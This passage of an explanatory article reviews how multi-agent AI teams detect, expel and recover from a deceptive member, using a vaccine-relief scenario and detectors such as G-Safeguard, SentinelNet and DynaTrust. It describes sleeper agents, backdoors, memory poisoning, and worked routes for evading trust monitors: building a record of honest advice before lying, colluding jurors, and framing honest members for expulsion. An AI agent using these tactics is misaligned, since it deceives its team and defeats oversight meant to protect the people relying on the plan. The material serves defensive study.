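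Newer studies measure the harm in other ways, such as the output that honest teams lost to suspicion in the kitchen experiment. In *The Consensus Trap*, joint writing took about 10% longer than a plain vote when the answers were generated in parallel. None of these experiments tested limits on permissions. Such limits don't require agents to suspect one another, so they may reduce cooperation less, but they can still hurt the plan. For example, a customs agent that doesn't know which clinics will receive the vaccines can't warn the team that one is in a district that requires a separate permit.

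## Monitoring members, removing them and repairing the plan

Restricted rights reduce the damage a false customs agent can do, but they don't reveal that it is false. Detecting it requires monitoring the team while it works. AgentXposed does this by questioning suspected agents. Other detectors only read the messages that agents already send, and compare an agent with the rest of its team, with a learned standard of good answers, or with its own record.

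### Looking for the odd one out

Graph-based detectors treat a team as a network, with agents as points and message channels as links. In *G-Safeguard*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained one on conversations with the attackers labelled. After each round, it converts the agents' text into lists of numbers and estimates the probability that each agent is malicious or has absorbed malicious content. It then cuts the suspects' outgoing links. The researchers trained it on teams of eight agents and also tried it on larger ones, including a network of 65, where the share of agents behaving wrongly or maliciously after three rounds fell from 51% to 12%.

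Labelled attacks are hard to collect, so Miao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BlindGuard*, trained a detector on normal conversations alone. It combines the numbers for an agent's answer with the averages for its neighbours and for the whole team, and a small neural network condenses them into a profile *z*. To create imitation attackers for training, the researchers added random noise to some agents' numbers. The network learned to give normal agents similar profiles and altered ones different profiles. In use, the suspicion score of agent *i* in a team of *N* is

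*a*(*i*) = −(1/*N*) Σ similarity(*z*(*i*), *z*(*j*)),

where the sum runs over all agents *j*. The less an agent resembles the others, the higher its score.

Miao and colleagues tested BlindGuard on teams that each had three compromised members, across four network layouts and three types of attack. They measured how often a detector would rate a randomly chosen attacker as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest agent; guessing would give 50%. BlindGuard reached between 60% and 94%, and G-Safeguard between 94% and 100%. But when G-Safeguard was trained only on malicious instructions and tested on poisoned memories, it reached only 60% to 64%, compared with 73% to 79% for BlindGuard. A detector that is nearly perfect against the attacks it was trained on can therefore do little better than chance against a new one.

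The test was easier than real use because there were always three attackers and BlindGuard always flagged the three most suspicious agents. Each time it missed an attacker, it wrongly flagged an honest agent. If the relief team used the same rule, BlindGuard would flag three of its five members, at least two of them honest. Unusual answers are also a better warning sign when every agent is answering the same question, as in most of these tests. An honest customs agent would stand out in the relief team because nobody else writes about customs.

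### Scoring what each agent writes

Agents can also check each other's work. In *PeerGuard*, Fan and Li (2025) had two agents write out their reasoning and each check whether the other's steps supported its answer. The method targets backdoors, which tend to make a model give the attacker's chosen answer with a gap in the reasoning before it. In tests with GPT-4o and Llama 3 on multiple-choice questions, the agents detected 75% to 96% of the backdoored answers. The false customs agent could easily pass this check, because "the crossing is closed, so take the other road" is valid reasoning from a false premise.

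Feng and Pan (2025), in *SentinelNet*, documented their scoring method more fully. They simulated attacks on debating agents and collected more than 100,000 training examples, each with a good and a misleading answer to the same question. They then trained a small language model to give each answer a score *R*, mainly by minimising

loss = −log σ(*R*(good) − *R*(misleading)),

where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss shrinks as the good answer's lead grows. During a debate, each protected agent scores every message, puts the senders of the *k* lowest-scoring messages on its own blacklist and ignores them from then on. Other agents may still listen to them.

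In the tests, teams of five honest agents and three adversaries debated questions from six sets. The adversaries used six kinds of attack, three of which were absent from the training data. SentinelNet classified between 85.9% and 92.1% of agents correctly, depending on the question set. It wrongly flagged 8% to 13% of honest agents and missed 9% to 14% of adversaries. The paper's abstract reports close to 100% detection within two rounds, which these figures don't support. Under the three strongest attacks, the teams answered 83% to 88% of questions correctly by the third round, compared with 97% to 98% without an attack.

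If SentinelNet wrongly flags each honest agent 10% of the time, and the mistakes are independent, it will flag at least one agent in about 41% of teams of five honest agents (1 − 0.9⁵). The rule also blacklists the *k* lowest-scoring agents even when the team has no intruder.

### Trust as a running balance

A sleeper agent behaves normally until its trigger appears, so the other detectors cannot find it before then. *DynaTrust* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) therefore keeps a trust score for each agent and updates it based on the agent's behavior. Every agent starts at 1.0. A small language model screens each instruction that one agent sends another and lets clearly harmless ones through. A jury of other agents judges the rest. The system picks jurors with high trust scores and roles that fit the subject, and weights each vote by the juror's trust score and stated confidence.

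The verdict then changes the sender's score. DynaTrust keeps two totals, α for safe conduct and β for unsafe conduct, and calculates

trust = α / (α + β).

DynaTrust adds *w* to α for a safe instruction and *w* × Ψ to β for an unsafe one. The weight *w* is larger for tasks where mistakes are more dangerous, and the penalty Ψ is much greater than 1, so trust falls faster than it rises. DynaTrust isolates an agent whose trust drops below a threshold such as 0.3.

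Suppose *w* is 1, Ψ is 10, and a new agent starts with α = 1 and β = 0. If its first contribution is a detected lie, its trust falls to 1/11 ≈ 0.09 and the system isolates it. If it makes ten honest contributions first, α is 11, and the first two detected lies lower its trust only to 0.52 and 0.35. The third lowers it to 0.27, and the system isolates the agent. If it makes thirty honest contributions first, the system isolates it only at the eighth detected lie. Roughly every four honest contributions allow the agent one more detected lie before isolation.

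An attacker can therefore earn trust with accurate, routine advice about tents and then lie about the vaccines. A higher weight for vaccine decisions would help. If *w* is 5 for those decisions, one lie after ten routine contributions lowers the agent's trust to 11/61 ≈ 0.18, so the system isolates it at once. After thirty routine contributions, however, the first lie would lower its trust only to 0.38, and it would stay on the team. The system could also let old evidence fade. If both totals shrink by a tenth before each update, two lies in a row are enough for isolation, however long the honest record. But an agent that lies once in every twenty-one contributions would never be isolated, with or without fading.

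Li and colleagues tested DynaTrust on teams that write code, using four agent frameworks and five language models. They made some programming agents sleepers and included one attack trigger for every five normal tasks.

| Method | Malicious actions blocked | Normal tasks completed | Normal tasks wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0% | 85.4% | – |
| Isolation after one failed check | 94.8% | 66.5% | 15.3% |
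| DynaTrust | 92.4% | 84.9% | 2.2% |

DynaTrust kept false alarms low by waiting before it isolated an agent, but in one run of 100 turns with 20 attacks, it isolated the sleeper only at turn 69. The jury can block individual instructions before isolation, but a short-lived team like the relief team might have finished its plan by then. The attacks also came from a collection of openly harmful requests, which are easier to recognise than a calmly worded report about a closed road.

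A starting score of 1.0 suits a team whose developer chose every member. If the relief team used this score, the customs agent would be fully trusted on arrival. Its role fits customs questions best, so it would also be a natural juror for them, along with any inspection agent it had brought in. Li and colleagues acknowledge that malicious agents that dominate one subject could protect one another in this way.

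### Detectors and changing teams

None of these experiments tested a detector on an outsider that joined during a run.

| Detector | What goes in | What comes out | Membership in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Safeguard | Messages and the network of links | A probability for each agent | Fixed during each run |
| BlindGuard | Answers and the network of links | A suspicion score for each agent | Fixed during each run |
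| PeerGuard | Another agent's reasoning and answer | A verdict on whether they match | Fixed pair |
| SentinelNet | Messages and a summary of the debate | A score for each message and a blacklist | Fixed, though agents could ignore one another |
| DynaTrust | Instructions between agents | A verdict on each instruction and a trust score | Fixed, except for replacing isolated agents |

Wang and colleagues suggest that G-Safeguard should cope with a constantly changing network because it worked on larger teams than those it trained on. This is plausible, but testing it on large teams with fixed membership doesn't show what happens when an unknown agent joins.

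DynaTrust comes closest to changing a team's membership. It replaces an agent that is no longer trusted with a replica that has the same role, a blank memory and a clean trust record. In the 100-turn run, the replica soon had a trust score of about 0.95, and it blocked a later attack. The relief organisation couldn't replicate the customs agent, because that agent runs on someone else's servers. A replica would also be no safer than the original if the fault lay in the underlying model.

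Most of these detectors also act after an agent has written something harmful, and sometimes after others have read it. Wang and colleagues note that some agents are already compromised by the time G-Safeguard identifies an attacker. Yang and colleagues' SAIGuard instead predicts how a message would change the team's state and can block it before delivery.

### Turning removal against honest members

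An attacker can also use any procedure for expelling agents. The false customs agent might try to remove the transport agent, which has information about the roads and could object to the detour. It could give the transport agent a false import rule and wait for it to repeat the rule under its own name. A detector that scores messages would then flag the transport agent. G-Safeguard deliberately flags agents that have absorbed bad information as well as those that introduced it. Temporarily isolating a deceived agent stops the false information from spreading, but expelling it permanently would penalize a legitimate member of the team.

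The customs agent could also accuse the transport agent directly. Suppose the team expels a member when two others accuse it, and each honest member has a 10% chance of wrongly joining an accusation. The customs agent needs support from only one of the three remaining honest members, so it succeeds with probability

1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%.

If expulsion takes three accusers, the customs agent needs two of those three members to join its accusation, and the probability falls to about 2.8%. But the stricter rule also protects the customs agent. If each of the four honest members has a 60% chance of recognising it as malicious, the team expels it 82% of the time when two accusers are enough, but only 48% of the time when three are needed.

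An expulsion also changes the ratio of honest to malicious members. The relief team can tolerate one Byzantine member among its five members. It still can if it loses one honest member, but not if it loses two and only three members remain.

Temporary suspension makes mistakes less harmful. The orchestrator can suspend an agent after one credible accusation, look for evidence that doesn't come from the accuser, and then either restore the agent or remove it. That evidence could be the border authority's answer if the dispute is about a report on a border crossing, or the two signed messages if the agent is accused of telling two members different things.

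### Numbered membership lists

Once the team decides to remove the customs agent, every member has to act on the same decision. If the transport agent still treats it as a member after the warehouse agent has started ignoring it, the two will plan from different information. Researchers in distributed computing met this problem in the 1980s, when they built services that ran on several computers and had to keep running after one of the computers crashed.

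Their solution was a group membership service, which gives every member the same numbered list of current members, called a view. Each arrival or departure creates a new view, and all working members see the views in the same order. For the relief team, view 1 could contain the four original specialists, view 2 would add the customs agent, and view 3 would remove it. If every message carries a view number, members can easily recognise and set aside a report that the customs agent sent in view 2 but that arrives during view 3. Some systems also make sure that the remaining members have received the same messages before they move to the next view.

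Early group membership services assumed that computers might crash but wouldn't send false messages. Michael Reiter's *A Secure Group Membership Protocol* (1996) describes a protocol that tolerates malicious members. Honest members control every membership change and see the same sequence of membership lists, or views, as long as fewer than a third of the members in each view are corrupted or have failed. The protocol removes a member only if at least one honest member considers it faulty, so corrupted members can't expel anyone by themselves.

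Protocols of this kind usually require more than two-thirds of the members to approve a change, which means four in a team of five. Any two groups of four share at least three members, at most one of which is the intruder. The team could adopt two conflicting versions of view 3 only if at least two honest members approved both, which they refuse to do. The customs agent won't vote for its own removal, so all four honest members have to approve it. If one of them has crashed, the change can stall, which is why Reiter's limit counts failed members as well as corrupted ones.

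The relief organisation runs its own orchestrator and trusts it, so the orchestrator can issue and sign each new view. A full agreement protocol makes more sense when several organisations form a team and none of them accepts another's orchestrator. Either way, numbered views would record who the members are and when each one joined, which A2A does not do.

If the members encrypt their discussion with a shared key, the orchestrator should generate a new one when an agent leaves and send it separately to each remaining member, so the departed agent can't read later messages. It should also change the key when an agent joins, because a newcomer that had recorded earlier encrypted traffic could otherwise read it. A new key doesn't protect messages the departed agent read while it was a member.

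### Cutting off the customs agent

Suppose the orchestrator has moved one of the ten vaccine pallets to a longer route because the customs agent reported that the northern crossing was closed. The border authority then replies that the crossing has been open all week. Whether the customs agent lied or made a mistake, the team can't use its advice any more.

The orchestrator first stops messages to and from the agent. It then cancels the agent's open tasks, discards its waiting messages and issues a new view. Blocking only outgoing messages, as G-Safeguard does, would let the agent keep reading what the team sends it and learn how the team detected it. In SentinelNet, members keep separate blacklists, so a member that still listens to the agent can pass its claims on to the others. DynaTrust starts the replica before it isolates the suspect, which lets work continue but gives the suspect a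 little more time. With vaccines at stake, a short gap in customs advice is probably a smaller risk than giving the suspect that extra time.

The orchestrator then revokes the agent's access by having the authorisation server cancel its tokens and the port's booking system reject them. Some services check only a token's signature and expiry time, so they may accept a cancelled token until it expires. The organisation should also change any secrets the agent could have read, such as a warehouse access code. Revocation stops new actions but does not cancel bookings the agent has already made or arranged. Yang and colleagues warn that it also may not recover authority or information that has already spread.

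The orchestrator then has to find the agents that the customs agent recruited or started. *When Child Inherits* (2026), which examines the security of agents that start other agents, describes three modes of memory inheritance: full, where the child can have everything in its parent's memory; partial, where it receives only a selected part; and "agent-agnostic", where it receives none. The orchestrator can use these modes to decide which agents to check first. It should treat a child with full inheritance as exposed to everything in its parent's memory. A child that inherited nothing could have received the false report only in other ways, such as through its instructions.

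The same model lets a child access only the resources its role requires, and sets rules for which agent may terminate which. If a child has unrestricted access, revoking its parent's credentials may leave the child able to book freight. If only the parent may stop the child, removing the parent first leaves nobody authorized to stop it. The orchestrator should therefore be able to stop any agent started within its system. It can't stop an inspection agent on the freight company's servers, but it can refuse that agent's messages and cancel its tokens.

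Honest members may have started helpers too. Suppose the transport agent launched a route-search agent that inherited its full conversation, including the report of the closed crossing. The transport agent later learns the truth, but its helper still has the old version. Hu (2026), in *The Delegation Danger Band*, studied child agents that inherit a conclusion their parent has since replaced. A child may act on the old conclusion even when it has evidence containing the right answer, and in Hu's experiments full inheritance harmed some smaller models. The experiments involved only cooperating agents, with no attacker. For the relief team, it would be safer to stop the route-search agent and start a new one from verified facts than to send it a correction.

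### Repairing the shipment plan

At this point the team has contained the attack, but the plan still includes the detour. Yang and colleagues distinguish containment from recovery because a malicious agent's effects can survive in memories, documents, credentials and other agents. In the work they reviewed, researchers studied recovery much less than the spread of attacks, and evaluated it less directly than prevention and containment.

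To find the affected parts of the plan, the orchestrator starts with every claim the customs agent made and follows the provenance records to the decisions that relied on it. It then looks for decisions based on those, including ones that honest members proposed. Without such records, it can compare the current plan with the copy it saved before the agent joined. This is cruder, since some of the changes will be unrelated to customs.

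| Plan step | What it relied on | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Tents and water filters leave by road | The organisation's own stock records | Keep |
| Vaccines avoid the northern crossing | The false report | Restore the northern route |
| One broker will clear the vaccines | An unconfirmed claim by the customs agent | Hold until the authority answers |
| Lorry booked for the detour | The transport agent's proposal, based on the false report | Cancel |
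| Extra refrigerated storage | The longer journey | Recalculate |
| Revised budget | The broker's fee and the storage cost | Recalculate |
| One pallet already on the detour | The false report | Decide immediately |

Even though the customs agent proved unreliable, some of its claims, such as its list of permits, may be correct, and discarding them all would waste time. The orchestrator should mark each claim as unverified and first check those that support decisions the team soon won't be able to reverse.

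The pallet on the road is the most urgent. Suppose the direct route takes 20 hours from the depot and the detour takes 50. After *t* hours on the detour, the lorry needs 50 − *t* more hours if it continues. If it turns back, it needs *t* hours to reach the depot and 20 more to deliver. Turning back is faster when

*t* + 20 < 50 − *t*, so *t* < 15.

After 15 hours, the attacker's route is the faster way to deliver this pallet, although the other nine pallets should still go through the northern crossing. If the vaccines keep for only 40 hours, they will spoil on the attacker's route, and turning back can save them only within the first 10 hours. Restoring the old plan without checking what has already happened could therefore make matters worse.

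For the remaining decisions, the orchestrator could return to the saved plan, which is quick but loses honest improvements made since, such as a corrected stock count. Editing the current plan keeps those improvements but may also keep effects of the lie that weren't recorded. The orchestrator could combine the two by starting from the saved plan and adding back only changes with independent support. It should also give the planning agents fresh conversations, because honest members in Yan's experiment kept repeating a lie after the witness who told it had gone.

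The team still needs customs advice. A replacement agent would have to pass admission control, and the same attacker might offer one under a new name. Meanwhile, the orchestrator can ask the border authority the most important questions.

Yang and colleagues end recovery by checking that the team has restored whatever the attack damaged. Here, the orchestrator would check that every remaining pallet has a route the authority has confirmed, a broker it recognises and enough time to arrive before the vaccines spoil. If any of these checks fails, the plan needs more work even though the customs agent has gone.
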